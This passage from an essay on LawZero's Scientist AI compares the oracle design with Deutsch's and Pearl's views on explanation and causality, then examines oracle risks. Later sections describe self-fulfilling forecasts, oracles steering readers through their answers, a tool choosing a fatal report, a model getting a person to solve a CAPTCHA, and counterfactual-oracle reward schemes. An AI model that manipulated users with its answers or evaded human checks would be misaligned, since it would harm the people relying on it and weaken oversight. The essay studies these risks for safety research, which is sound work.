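Suppose the data include a doctor's written claim that a certain compound lowers blood pressure. The doctor may have written this because they work for the manufacturer, or because they are repeating what colleagues believe. A system that considered only explanations like these could become very good at predicting what doctors write without ever estimating whether the compound works.

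Bengio and colleagues therefore require that, whenever a source asserts X, the Explainer include "X is true" among the possible explanations. The Predictor must then assign X a probability, which training adjusts according to how well X helps explain the records. This trains the system to judge facts even in fields where nearly all the data are claims.

Bengio and colleagues expect the AI's theory to include such facts because one fact can explain many records. If a compound works, for example, that helps explain trial measurements, a rival company's reports and articles in several languages. A theory without that fact would need a separate explanation for each. Since the prior favours short theories, the theory with the fact should be more probable. They state this as an assumption and have not proved it.

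The weak point is that "the compound works" and "well-informed people believe the compound works" explain almost the same records. If the network gave the first sentence the meaning of the second, it would be imitating people again. Bengio and colleagues reply that the same words also appear in measurements, deductions and contradictions, and that a hidden second meaning would have to fit all of these and would make the theory longer. This is plausible in medicine, where trials sometimes overturn what doctors believe. It is less reassuring for questions on which nobody has measured anything, because there the evidence may never distinguish the two meanings.

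### Three sources and three copies

A calculation shows what contextualization is meant to achieve. Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 0.2, and a typical source will assert it with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. The odds that the claim is true start at 1 to 4, and each independent source that asserts it multiplies them by 0.8/0.2 = 4.

| Evidence | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
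|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 4 | 0.20 |
| One source | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| Two independent sources | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |
| Three independent sources | 16 to 1 | 0.94 |
| Three copies of one source | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| Three sources, with an even chance beforehand that two copied the other | 1.6 to 1 | 0.61 |

Copies add no evidence, because the second and third pages would contain the same claim whether or not it was true. This is why each record needs its source and date. In practice, it will often be unclear whether sources are independent, and the last row shows how the Explainer could help by generating the hypothesis "Two of these sources copied the other". Agreement among the three sources raises the probability of copying from 50% to about 75%. Averaging the copied and independent cases gives 0.61.

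If people would claim on their website that the Earth is flat whatever the evidence, their claim multiplies the odds of a flat Earth by 1, so even a million such pages would not change those odds.

After three independent sources have asserted the claim, the chance that it is true is 0.94, but a text predictor would estimate the chance that a fourth source will assert it, which is 0.76.

The Predictor would also have to learn how reliable the sources are, because that determines how their agreement should change the claim's probability. If all three asserted falsehoods with probability 0.8 and truths with probability 0.2, their agreement would lower the claim's probability from 0.2 to about 0.004. The Predictor can't tell from their agreement alone whether they are reliable. It needs to have seen them make claims that it could compare with measurements, or with other sources whose record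 it knows.

### Epistemic caution and the accuracy claim

An oracle does most harm when it is confident and wrong. Bengio and colleagues define a failure of caution as an answer that is much more confident than the posterior justifies. For a chosen margin $\rho$, the Predictor fails on a question if

$$Q(y \mid x) > 1 - \tfrac{\rho}{2} \quad \text{while} \quad P_n(y \mid x) < 1 - \rho,$$

or if it makes the mirror-image error near zero. With $\rho = 0.1$, it fails if it gives a statement more than 95% when the evidence supports less than 90%, or less than 5% when the evidence supports more than 10%. The Predictor is epistemically cautious if, for every $\rho$ between 0 and 1, the share of users' questions on which it fails shrinks towards zero as training continues.

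This standard doesn't count an answer of 50% as a failure when the evidence supports 90%, because the answer isn't confident. It also allows overconfidence on questions that people rarely ask, which might include the ones for which they most need an oracle.

The accuracy claim is that, with enough data and computing power, the Predictor will come close to the posterior, be epistemically cautious, and not confidently misread the statements people ask about. This claim mainly assumes that training makes $Q$ converge to the posterior on the questions people actually ask, and that the Predictor learns what statements mean well enough to treat ambiguous ones as uncertain. The wider argument also assumes that the system can express a correct theory, that more data will keep helping to identify it, and that the same causes will operate in the future as in the past.

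The proof of caution is short. Caution can fail only when $Q$ and the posterior differ by more than $\rho/2$, which becomes rare if $Q$ converges. Nearly all the difficulty is therefore in the assumption that $Q$ converges.

"Accurate" here means close to the posterior, which can be far from the truth. If three forgers passed off their work as independent sources and nothing in the data revealed this, the posterior in the example above would be 0.94, and a Predictor that answered 0.94 would count as accurate even if the claim were false. No reasoner can do better than its evidence, but users would have to remember that the guarantee covers only how well the system uses that evidence.

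### Objections to the accuracy claim

The most practical objection is that Bengio and colleagues say what contextualization must achieve but give no algorithm for it. They propose a conservative approach in which the program would record nearly everything as a claim, check the data for suspicious entries, and have the system express more doubt or abstain where the data might be faulty.

That default is sensible because one mistake does much more harm than the other. If the program files a real measurement as "the laboratory reported this", the evidence counts for slightly less. If it files a false claim as a fact, the claim gets a probability of 1, which no contrary evidence can lower. It is also unclear which statements should count as facts. The 2026 paper gives "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example, and LawZero's summary gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer", although neither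 is a single measurement, a program's output or a theorem. Elsewhere, Bengio and colleagues want the data to present scientific theories as claims so that the system can question the consensus, which means someone will have to decide which parts of science it may doubt.

The reply works better for moral and other contested claims, which seem to raise the same problem because philosophers disagree about whether such claims can be true at all. Everyone can agree that a particular person said "torture is wrong", so the dataset can record that they said it without labeling the claim itself true or false. The drawback is that the accuracy argument covers only statements that are definitely true or false, and Bengio and colleagues don't guarantee that the system would find moral truths.

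Critics may also doubt that a system could learn to judge facts in history or politics, where the data would contain hardly any factual records. Bengio and colleagues answer that the rule about "A said X" gives the Predictor practice in every field, and that scientific data give it direct examples of factual statements. They admit that only experiments can show whether this is enough, and suggest testing whether the Predictor answers "X" differently from "A said X", whether its answers survive paraphrase and translation, and whether it handles contradictions properly. These tests would catch an inconsistent system, but not necessarily one that consistently confused truth with informed opinion.

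Exact Bayesian inference is impossible at this scale, so the system will always approximate it. Bengio and colleagues rely on the Explainer to reduce the error, and on safety margins and abstention to handle the rest. But an approximation can also miss the right theory altogether. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares the search for theories to looking for all the world's mountains with poor eyesight and an altimeter, since a higher peak may always remain undiscovered. The paper proposes giving the system every theory that human scientists have suggested. That would stop it from overlooking known ideas, but it can't ensure that the system finds the new ones people would most like an oracle to explain. When the 2025 proposal appeared, researchers had tried these inference methods only on short theories in narrow fields, with networks much smaller than those of leading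 AI systems.

Finally, the guarantees hold only in the limit, as data and computing power grow without end. Bengio and colleagues reply that this is normal in learning theory, and that users can allow for the remaining error. If the Predictor gives 97% and is almost certainly within two points of the posterior, then the evidence supports at least 95%. This reasoning is sound, but they leave how to measure the error to future work, so users can't yet tell how much margin to allow. The error rate also doesn't have to fall steadily as data and computing power grow, so a larger system might temporarily do worse than a smaller one.

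These objections don't refute the design. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge most of them, and assistants have no comparable guarantee even in theory. But the design's advantage over assistants is so far only theoretical, while assistants have been tested for years.

### Where the work stands

LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropic backers. In September 2026, it announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to CAD 300 million more (LawZero, 2026). According to Be Giant's November 2026 magazine article *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. They will first be used as a guardrail that estimates the risk that another AI system's proposed action would cause harm and blocks the action if that risk is too high.

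Few experiments have been published. In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed three papers, none of which reported on a trained Predictor. Two describe the Scientist AI programme. The third reports an experiment in which existing language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families could often detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity and identify the affected sentence. Fornasiere and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that LawZero was building the system in stages and testing each component. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper on the Predictor lists tests of contextualization and epistemic caution among the remaining work.

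The first products may differ considerably from the system in the accuracy argument. The short-term plan in the 2025 proposal was to make a guardrail by further training an existing language model to generate explanatory hypotheses, whereas the 2026 argument concerns a Predictor trained from scratch on only contextualized data. Bengio and colleagues say that retraining a language model this way could provide evidence about whether their methods make a system safer and better at reasoning. A guardrail also has an easier task than an oracle, since it only needs to judge whether an action is too risky. If the 2027 products work, they will show that the method can estimate risks usefully, but not yet that it can answer and explain whatever people ask.

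## The view that predicting correctly is not explaining

LawZero wants its Predictor to estimate the probability of any statement and its Explainer to supply reasons. The physicist David Deutsch argues that predictions alone, however accurate, would never supply reasons. The computer scientist Judea Pearl makes a related argument about causes, that someone who has only watched the world can't work out what would happen if people changed it.

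### An oracle that only predicts

In *The Theory of Everything*, the opening chapter of his book *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), Deutsch imagines that an extraterrestrial scientist gives us an "oracle" that can predict the outcome of any possible experiment but provides no explanations. He uses it to argue against instrumentalism, the view that a scientific theory is only an instrument for making predictions. He quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who wrote that "it simply doesn't matter" whether we ascribe the motion of planets to gravitational fields or to curved space and time, as long as we can predict what astronomers will see. If instrumentalism were right, anyone who had the oracle would have no further use for theories, except as entertainment.

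Deutsch asks how people could build a spaceship using an oracle that predicts the result of any experiment but gives no explanations. They would have to give it a design and the details of a test flight. If it predicted that the ship would explode on take-off, they would still need to understand how the ship was supposed to work in order to prevent the explosion. Scientists would also need a theory to know which experiment to ask about. The oracle would therefore replace experiments, and save the lives of some test pilots, but it would not replace theories. Deutsch adds that we already have such an oracle, the physical world, which gives the result of any experiment we perform without explaining it.

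The engineers could write a program that submits one design after another until the oracle predicts a safe flight. This would work for small problems, so Deutsch goes too far when he says that the oracle would be no help in producing a design. But a ship with just 100 yes-or-no choices has about $10^{30}$ possible designs, and checking a billion per second would take 40 trillion years. The engineers would need to know which changes were worth trying, and knowing that is a large part of understanding a spaceship.

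Deutsch concedes that a perfect weather forecast might satisfy us almost as well as an explanation. Real forecasts are imperfect, so forecasters say how they arrived at them. If they predict wind tomorrow, it matters whether they attribute it to a nearby area of high pressure or a more distant hurricane, because a small error about the hurricane could be disastrous. Users of an AI oracle that is sometimes wrong also need reasons, partly to judge when to doubt it.

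The philosopher Stephen Toulmin drew a similar distinction in *Foresight and Understanding* (1961). Babylonian astronomers forecast events in the sky with great skill by finding arithmetical patterns in their records, but they had little idea why the patterns held. The Greek philosophers of Ionia speculated about what the heavenly bodies were but could forecast almost nothing. Toulmin concluded that forecasting is a craft that applies science, while the main aim of science is understanding. His example also shows that proposed explanations need to be checked, since many of the Ionian theories were wrong.

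### Explanations that are hard to vary

Deutsch therefore needs a way to tell a good explanation from a bad one. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he proposes that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that every detail plays a role in the explanation, so changing any of them would stop it from accounting for what it is meant to explain.

He compares two explanations of the seasons. In a Greek myth, Hades, god of the underworld, kidnaps Persephone, goddess of spring. Her mother, Demeter, negotiates her release, but a magic seed compels Persephone to return to the underworld once a year. Each time she leaves, Demeter grieves and makes the world cold. In the modern explanation, the Earth's axis is tilted relative to its orbit, so each hemisphere leans towards the Sun for half the year and away for the other half.

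Both explanations are testable. If Demeter's grief cools the whole world, winter must come everywhere at once, and a visit to Australia would refute the myth. Deutsch objects that a storyteller could easily repair it. Demeter might banish the warmth from her surroundings to the southern hemisphere. Or Persephone might have escaped and return each spring to take revenge on Hades by cooling his caverns, which pushes hot air up to the surface. This last story fits the same facts but reverses most of what the original asserts.

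The tilt explanation is much harder to repair. At 50 degrees north, a tilt of 23.4 degrees puts the midday Sun 63.4 degrees above the horizon in June and 16.6 degrees in December, so the ground gets about three times as much midday sunlight in June. With a tilt of 10 degrees it would get only one and a half times as much, and with no tilt there would be no difference. Nobody can adjust the angle to suit the weather, because anyone can measure it from the length of a stick's shadow. The same angle also implies opposite seasons in the two hemispheres and a midnight Sun near the poles, so an ancient Greek who had thought of the tilt could have predicted the seasons in places that no one he knew had visited. Deutsch calls this the reach of an explanation.

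The 37 curves that forecasters fit to a harbour's tides explain little by this standard or by Woodward's, because the same curves, with different sizes and delays, would fit any other harbour equally well. Deutsch is harsher about such methods in his 2009 talk *A new way to explain explanation*, where he says that predicting a statistical trend will continue, without a hard-to-vary account of its cause, amounts to saying "a wizard did it".

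A commenter in the online discussion *David Deutsch: A New Way to Explain Explanation* complains that "hard to vary" just means "lacking unnecessary details". Deutsch's answer is that "Demeter did it" contains no unnecessary details but is still easy to vary, since any other god could replace Demeter. For the same reason, he rejects the rule of always preferring the simplest explanation, so he would presumably distrust Scientist AI's preference for short theories.

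However, LawZero's method favours not only short theories but also those that gave a higher probability to what was observed, which captures much of what Deutsch wants. A theory that fits any outcome loses ground each time a more specific theory predicts correctly. Suppose the southern seasons could match the northern ones, be reversed, be irregular or not exist. The tilt theory gives reversed seasons a probability of 1, while a myth that could accommodate all four equally well gives them only 1/4. When travellers report reversed seasons, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in favour of the tilt theory by four.

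A deeper disagreement remains. Deutsch denies that we can reliably justify any theory as true or even probable, whereas Scientist AI outputs only probabilities. He has a point about grand theories, because nobody can list rivals that nobody has thought of yet. But someone deciding whether to take a drug needs to know how likely it is to work, and researchers can check such probabilities by counting how often the predictions come true.

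### Seeing, doing and imagining

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Pearl sorts questions into three levels.

| Level | Example | Notation |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | How likely is a customer who buys toothpaste to buy floss? | $P(y \mid x)$ |
| Doing | What will happen to sales if we double the price? | $P(y \mid do(x))$ |
| Imagining | Would my headache have gone if I had not taken the aspirin? | $P(y_x \mid x', y')$ |

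The word "do" marks the difference between finding that something has a certain value and giving it that value. Pearl claims that we can't answer questions at one level using only information from a lower one. For example, sales records can't show how doubling the price will affect sales, because customers may react differently than they did when the price rose for some other reason.

More data would not help. Suppose a survey asks 1,000 people whether they take a supplement, whether they exercise, and whether they are healthy.

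| | Take the supplement | Don't take it |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise | 360 of 400 healthy | 90 of 100 healthy |
| Don't exercise | 30 of 100 healthy | 120 of 400 healthy |
| Everyone | 390 of 500 healthy | 210 of 500 healthy |

Of the people who take the supplement, 78% are healthy, compared with 42% of those who don't. One explanation is that the supplement gives people energy, so they exercise more, which makes them healthier. Another is that the supplement does nothing, and people who already exercise are more likely to buy it. Both explanations fit every number in the table, and would still fit however many people were surveyed.

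They differ on what would happen if a government gave the supplement to everyone. If it provides energy, 800 of the 1,000 people would exercise and 780 would be healthy. If it does nothing, 500 would exercise, as they do now, and 600 would be healthy. A system that had learned the survey perfectly would correctly predict that a person who takes the supplement has a 78% chance of being healthy, but it could not tell whether giving the supplement to everyone would result in 780 healthy people or 600.

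An extra fact can settle the matter. If records showed that people took up exercise before they bought the supplement, the energy explanation would fail, since a cause can't come after its effect. In Pearl's own methods, a researcher states what may cause what, and a program works out whether the data and those assumptions together can answer the question. Pearl stresses that the assumptions sometimes can't be tested against the data, so the answer depends on whether they are right.

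Experiments are not enough to answer questions at the top level. Suppose half the patients who take a drug in a trial recover, and so do half of those who don't take it. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would have stayed ill and harm everyone who would have recovered. The trial's results would be the same either way, but only in the second case did the drug cause the recovery of a patient who took it and got better.

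Deutsch's oracle can answer any question about what would happen if we did something, because an experiment means doing something and observing the result. Deutsch is therefore asking for more than Pearl's second level. The oracle would even do well by Woodward's what-if standard, but it would answer what-if questions one at a time and leave its users to discover what the answers had in common. Woodward's standard is therefore more useful for exposing an AI system's bad explanations than for proving that the system can provide good ones.

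### Learning causes without acting

Critics have used Pearl's argument against Scientist AI. If two things are correlated, the first may cause the second, the second may cause the first, something else may cause both, or the researcher may have picked an unrepresentative sample. A child finds out which explanation is right by pushing things over. Scientist AI would take no actions, so these critics conclude that it could never learn which causal theory is correct, and that AI agents free to investigate would always be better scientists. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the same criticism of almost all current language models, arguing that they learn only from observational data and so can't get beyond the level of seeing.

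That objection confuses two meanings of observation. A system that only reads runs no experiments itself, but it can read about experiments that other people ran. If someone tossed a coin to decide who got the supplement and wrote down what happened, the record contains data from an intervention.

In *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025) tested whether a text predictor could learn from records of interventions. They generated 59,049 small causal systems, each with four variables that could raise or lower one another, and described them in an artificial language. For most systems, the training text included noisy records of interventions and correct answers to counterfactual questions. For 1,000 systems, it included only the records. The trained network answered counterfactual questions about those 1,000 systems with an average error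 of 0.016. Always giving the average answer would have produced an error of 2.2.

This refutes the claim that a network trained only to predict text can never get past seeing. It doesn't establish that ordinary text is enough, since the systems were tiny and the network was trained on tens of thousands of similar ones with the answers supplied. *CausalNTP* (2026) reports, from both theory and experiments, that next-word prediction alone does not reliably produce a causal predictor when causes and effects appear in a different order in training and in use. Including counterfactuals in the training data mattered most.

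In a 2023 interview quoted in *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind*, Pearl said ChatGPT had made him reconsider his proof, because he had not allowed for training text that "would itself contain causal information". He added that the programs can cite this information without experiencing any of the underlying data. According to a February 2026 social media post reproduced in *Scaling won't get you to AGI* (2026), Pearl still thinks that larger language models will not reach general intelligence. In the post's hospital example, the models receive only what doctors wrote about treatments, not the raw data.

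LawZero's design partly addresses this complaint. Bengio and colleagues want the training data to include observations from medical studies and measurements from replicated experiments, recorded as facts. In the causal theories that the Predictor weighs, a cause may not come later than its effect. People could also ask the Predictor directly about the consequences of an intervention. Bengio and colleagues accept that the data will leave some causal models indistinguishable. In the supplement example, a Predictor that assigned the two explanations equal probability would average 78% and 60%, and predict a 69% chance that a person handed the supplement would be healthy. That answer would not settle whether the supplement works, but it would reflect the uncertainty.

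It could also suggest how to find out. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* likens Scientist AI to a theoretical scientist, who only generates hypotheses, and theorists have long relied on other people to run experiments. The obvious experiment here is for a clinic to give the supplement to 500 people chosen at random out of 1,000. If the supplement provides energy, about 390 of them would be healthy, compared with 210 of the rest. If it does nothing, about 300 people in each group would be healthy.

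Choosing an informative experiment is usually harder, and researchers have begun to measure how well AI systems do it. *CausaLab* (2026) gives a system some past measurements of an imaginary crystal and lets it change a limited number of the crystal's properties to see what happens. The system must then apply what it has learned to another crystal with the same hidden mechanism. Here the system makes the changes itself, but a system that only answered questions could name a change for a person to make.

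This would be slower, as the critics say, because an agent can run a thousand simulated experiments while a committee considers one proposal. But in medicine, where a trial takes years, asking permission may add little delay, and the people asked can refuse a dangerous experiment.

### LeCun on models that predict without explaining

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, is more relaxed about doing without explanations. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with Google's James Manyika, he welcomes models that predict accurately and much faster than a calculation from basic laws, even if they don't necessarily explain anything. For some phenomena, little more than prediction may be possible. For example, two sheets of carbon, each one atom thick, become a superconductor when one is rotated by 1.1 degrees relative to the other, and LeCun doubts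 that a few equations could usefully describe such behaviour.

He also thinks such models can produce designs. A world model, as he uses the term, takes the state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the next state. An engineer can specify the result she wants, such as a catalyst that separates hydrogen from oxygen, and have a program search for actions that produce it. This is the same method as trying out spaceships on Deutsch's oracle. LeCun acknowledges that an exhaustive search would take impossibly long for most interesting problems.

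His solution is abstraction. The gas law $PV = nRT$ predicts the pressure of a gas from its volume, temperature and amount, and ignores the position and speed of every molecule. Astronomers had complicated rules for predicting when some planets would seem to move backwards across the sky. The reason for this motion became obvious once they described the Earth as a planet that overtakes others on its way round the Sun. LeCun considers the search for such descriptions the root of science, and he wants AI systems to learn them instead of trying to predict every detail.

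Deutsch would surely agree that putting the Sun at the center was an explanation. But people could read that description, whereas a neural network may store its equivalent as thousands of unlabeled numbers. The engineer would then have her catalyst without chemists learning why it works. That may be enough for a factory or a patient who needs a drug, but not for an oracle that is supposed to teach.

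LeCun also points out that astronomers can't influence the planets and still have models that are "kind of causal". The comparison overstates what machines can learn from observation alone, since astronomers can draw on physics that other scientists have tested in laboratories. But it does support the idea that a system can understand things it has never manipulated, provided that someone has experimented on something relevant.

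### Whether machines can create new explanations

Deutsch argues that nobody derives explanations from data. People watched the stars for thousands of years and saw only dots. Someone had to guess that the dots were distant suns before others could criticise and test the idea. Some of his readers conclude that language models, which learn from existing text, can only recombine existing ideas and will never come up with a new explanation.

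Deutsch stipulated that his oracle gives no explanations, and showed that perfect predictions would not make up for their absence. His thought experiment therefore leaves open whether a system trained to predict might also explain, or whether engineers could add a part that does.

Deutsch's later work even offers some support for the opposite view. He notes that someone who has seen many conjuring shows can predict that the balls will vanish from under the cups, but can't tell whether the trick would work with lighted candles unless they know how it is done. He then argues that no prediction is entirely free of explanation, because even the simplest rule of thumb relies on background knowledge about where it applies. He is thinking of the people who use the rule, but if a machine keeps predicting correctly in unfamiliar situations, something inside it may be functioning as an explanation,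 and experimenters can look for it.

Remixing also doesn't separate machines from people clearly enough to support the argument, because Deutsch says human minds create theories by "rearranging, combining, altering and adding to existing ideas", with the intention of improving on them. The difference would have to lie in that intention, or in the criticism that follows. A machine can do at least some of the criticism. For example, Scientist AI's Predictor would judge the Explainer's hypotheses, although Deutsch would object to its using probabilities.

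Deutsch thinks the obstacle can be overcome. In a 2012 essay for the magazine Aeon, he argued that the laws of physics imply that a machine could think as creatively as a person, but that nobody would build one without first understanding how people create explanations. His critics reply that developers built machines that write fluent prose before anyone understood how people do it. Creativity might be different, but Deutsch's argument gives no reason why it must be. LeCun, who also thinks that new ideas are necessary, has no doubt that machines will eventually match people in science.

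AI systems have proved open mathematical conjectures with constructions that no mathematician had thought of, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they only repeat what they have read. Explaining why something happens in nature takes more than a proof, because the theory must also agree with experiments. Deutsch's criterion suggests a way to test such explanations. An examiner could ask a system to explain a real result and then, in a separate conversation, to explain the opposite result as though it had happened. If the two explanations sound equally good, neither has much value.

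## The view that a powerful oracle would be neither safe nor neutral

Deutsch and Pearl doubt that prediction is enough for explanation. Other critics think an oracle would be dangerous even if it could predict and explain superbly. People consult an oracle to act on its answers, so those answers affect the world even if the oracle can do nothing else. These critics also doubt that a system could answer hard questions well without pursuing goals, that oracles could compete with AI agents, and that honest answers would be safe to give to everyone.

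### Forecasts that make themselves true

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom warned in their 2012 paper that oracles could still be dangerous. An oracle with aims of its own could pursue them by choosing what to tell people. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, suggest that very weak versions of such a system already exist as news feeds that influence users by showing them stories that confirm their views.

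An oracle might also steer events without such aims. Abram Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* is a story about a machine that predicts everything from the weather to politics. If people act on its forecasts, some forecasts will come true only because people read them.

Suppose an oracle publishes a forecast of the probability that a bank will fail. If the forecast is at most 0.5, depositors stay calm and the bank fails with probability 0.05. If it is higher, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails with probability 0.95. Forecasts of 0.05 and 0.95 would therefore both be accurate. An oracle would be perfectly calibrated if it always published 0.05 for banks like this, or if it always published 0.95. Accuracy is no basis for choosing between the two forecasts, although depositors would strongly prefer the lower one.

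Training could make matters worse if developers rewarded the oracle for small errors on its published forecasts, because that would reward it for causing a panic. A common score for a forecast is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with failure counted as 1 and survival as 0. An accurate forecast of $p$ has an average squared error of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.0475 for both 0.05 and 0.95. But if a panic made the bank fail with probability 0.99, an accurate forecast of 0.99 would have an average squared error of only 0.0099, about a fifth as large.

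The forecast with the best score may not even be accurate. Suppose that publishing a forecast $q$ makes the probability that the bank fails $0.5 + 0.8(q - 0.5)$. The only accurate forecast is 0.5, and its average squared error is 0.25. If the oracle publishes a forecast of 1 instead, the bank fails with probability 0.9, and the average squared error falls to 0.1. The same training would therefore reward a false and harmful forecast.

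Sometimes no accurate forecast exists, because the forecast changes the outcome. Suppose an oracle forecasts the probability that a bank will fail, and a regulator rescues the bank only if the forecast is above 0.5. The bank fails with probability 0.05 if it is rescued and 0.95 if it is not. Any forecast of 0.5 or less is therefore too low, and any higher forecast is too high. An explanation would be more useful here than a number. The oracle could answer that the bank will probably fail unless the regulator rescues it, which is true whatever the regulator does.

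None of this requires an oracle to understand itself. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* points out that a system with only a vague model of itself might still notice that its predictions always seem to come true. It could then treat its own forecast of an event as a reason to expect that event.

The seriousness of the problem depends on the training data. A language model that learns to predict existing text can't improve its score by influencing anyone, because the text is already written. The risk arises when developers train a system on what happened after people read its answers. Someone who often asks an oracle what they will do next, and tends to follow the answer, becomes easier to predict. Each round of retraining could then reinforce the habits that earlier answers encouraged, without anyone intending it.

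### Whether good answers require a goal

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the charity that Karnofsky criticised, argues that an oracle can't avoid having goals. According to the summary of his argument in the Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Oracle AI*, very few of the things an oracle could believe are correct, so something must select the correct beliefs. That makes the oracle an optimisation process whose goal is to believe correct things.

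The argument is weaker than it looks because "goal" can mean either a standard for which outputs count as successes or a preference about the world. A program that looks for the factors of a large number has a goal in the first sense. It tries many candidates and rejects nearly all of them, but it has no preference about what anyone does with the factors. Selecting true beliefs is an optimisation process of this kind, and it doesn't by itself give a system preferences about the world.

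Requests for plans are harder to keep separate from action, because the system has to compare plans by their effects. *Tools want to become agents* observes that the best plan will make efficient use of the users' resources, including energy, money and influence. The AI system is itself one of their most useful resources, so the best plan may be to let it act. An honest tool would recommend this even if it had no desire to be free.

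The choice of wording raises a similar problem. The online discussion *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"* includes an extreme example in which a medical program searches for the report that will get rid of a patient's disease. It picks one so frightening that the patient dies, which ends the disease. One participant replies that this program would be an agent, because a tool would tend to separate finding an answer from choosing how to present it.

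That separation is difficult for an oracle meant to explain things well, because fitting an explanation to a listener requires predicting how the listener will respond. Choosing the words that best help a pupil solve new problems seems fairly harmless, but choosing those most likely to make the pupil come back tomorrow, or agree with the system, is manipulation. A system might use the same model of the pupil for either purpose, so the safety of the explanation depends on which response the developers reward.

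### Competition from agents

The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that tools of the kind Karnofsky proposed would be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than agents trained by reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards). An oracle has to wait for a person to read each answer and decide what to do, while an agent can act immediately. An agent can also improve its own learning by choosing the actions that would teach it most.

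*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that companies are trying to build agents because customers want them. It also argues that AI systems take more initiative as developers train them on harder problems. One of its examples is an OpenAI model that thought of a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots.

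Gwern was largely right about the economics, since the leading companies now sell agents. His claim about intelligence is less certain. Today's agents learn much of what they know by predicting text, before they take any actions, which suggests that a system can learn a great deal without acting. Oracles can also be useful without replacing agents, and more agents could even increase demand for guardrails like the one LawZero plans.

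Even if Gwern is completely right, it follows only that building a safe oracle would not stop other people from building dangerous agents, not that an oracle would be unsafe.

### The people who ask

People with opposite aims can both want accurate answers from an oracle. Some researchers see this as an advantage, because developers can build the system without first settling whose values it should have. But accuracy offers no protection against a malicious user. A health minister and a terrorist might both ask which changes would make a virus spread faster, and an oracle built only to give accurate answers would tell them both.

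Well-meaning people can also ask for the wrong thing. If someone asks how to minimise the number of human deaths in the future, one correct answer is to stop people having children, because people who are never born can't die. That answer would be harmless if readers dismissed it, but more dangerous if the plan were so technical that nobody noticed what it would do.

An oracle could refuse some questions, but somebody would have to decide which ones. An audience member raised a version of this problem after Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025). Bengio answered that what counts as right and wrong should be "a social choice", which he hoped would be made in a democracy. That is a reasonable aim, but an oracle's design cannot ensure it. A government or company that had the only powerful oracle could block everyone else's dangerous questions while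 asking its own.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a way to stop an oracle from gaining anything by influencing its readers. As a worst case, they assume the system is an extremely intelligent agent that will do whatever earns the most reward. Their design, which they call a counterfactual oracle, is rewarded only for answers that no one sees.

After the oracle answers, a random draw decides what happens to the answer. Usually people read it, and the oracle gets a reward of zero whatever they do next. Occasionally the answer stays hidden, and an automatic system waits to see what happens in the world and scores it. The reward is

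$$R = I_E \times S(F, o)$$

where $o$ is the oracle's answer and $F$ is the true value of whatever the question was about. $I_E$ is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people read it. $S$ is a proper scoring rule, meaning one that gives the best average score to an oracle that reports its real expectation. The squared error with a minus sign in front, $-(F-o)^2$, is an example.

The oracle can't affect $F$ in the cases that count toward its reward, because nobody has read its answer. Its expected reward is highest when it answers $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E)$, the expected value of $F$ if the answer stays hidden. It has to answer this way every time, because it has no advance information about which answers people will read.

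In the first bank example, a hidden forecast can't start a panic. If the bank would fail with probability 0.05 when the forecast is hidden, the oracle does best by answering 0.05, and this answer remains accurate when depositors read it. In the example with the regulator, the bank would probably fail if nobody saw a warning, so the oracle answers 0.95. The regulator reads this and rescues the bank, which makes the forecast inaccurate, but it gave the regulator the warning it needed.

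Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the difference with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the predictions, the companies' profits ranged from 25 down to 0 in steps of 1. If people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if the published prediction was 6. An accurate published prediction would have been 10.5, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. During training, the network's error on hidden predictions fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not.

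The design therefore gives up some accuracy for safety, and the loss is greatest where people respond most strongly to the answers. It also works only for questions that an automatic system can score later. If someone asks whether a new treatment works, researchers must test it whenever the answer stays hidden, or the oracle has no incentive to answer correctly. People also must not ask a second oracle the same question after the first answer is hidden. Otherwise, the first oracle might predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

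If only one answer in a hundred stays hidden, the system learns from only one question in a hundred, so it would learn very slowly from questions that take a long time to settle, such as those that need medical trials. Armstrong and O'Rourke also consider oracles that developers score on answers people do read. These work best when publishing an answer doesn't change which answer is best. They are least suited to questions where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely by naming it.

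The greatest limitation for an explaining oracle is that the reward rule covers predictions but not explanations. An automatic system can check a prediction that a bank will fail by waiting for the outcome, but waiting won't show whether "because depositors panicked" was a good explanation. It also can't measure whether an explanation teaches people anything while the explanation is hidden from them.

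### LawZero's reply

Armstrong and O'Rourke start with an oracle that has goals and arrange its rewards so that it gains nothing from manipulation. Bengio and colleagues at LawZero take inspiration from earlier counterfactual designs like this one, but they want to train a Predictor that never develops preferences about the world.

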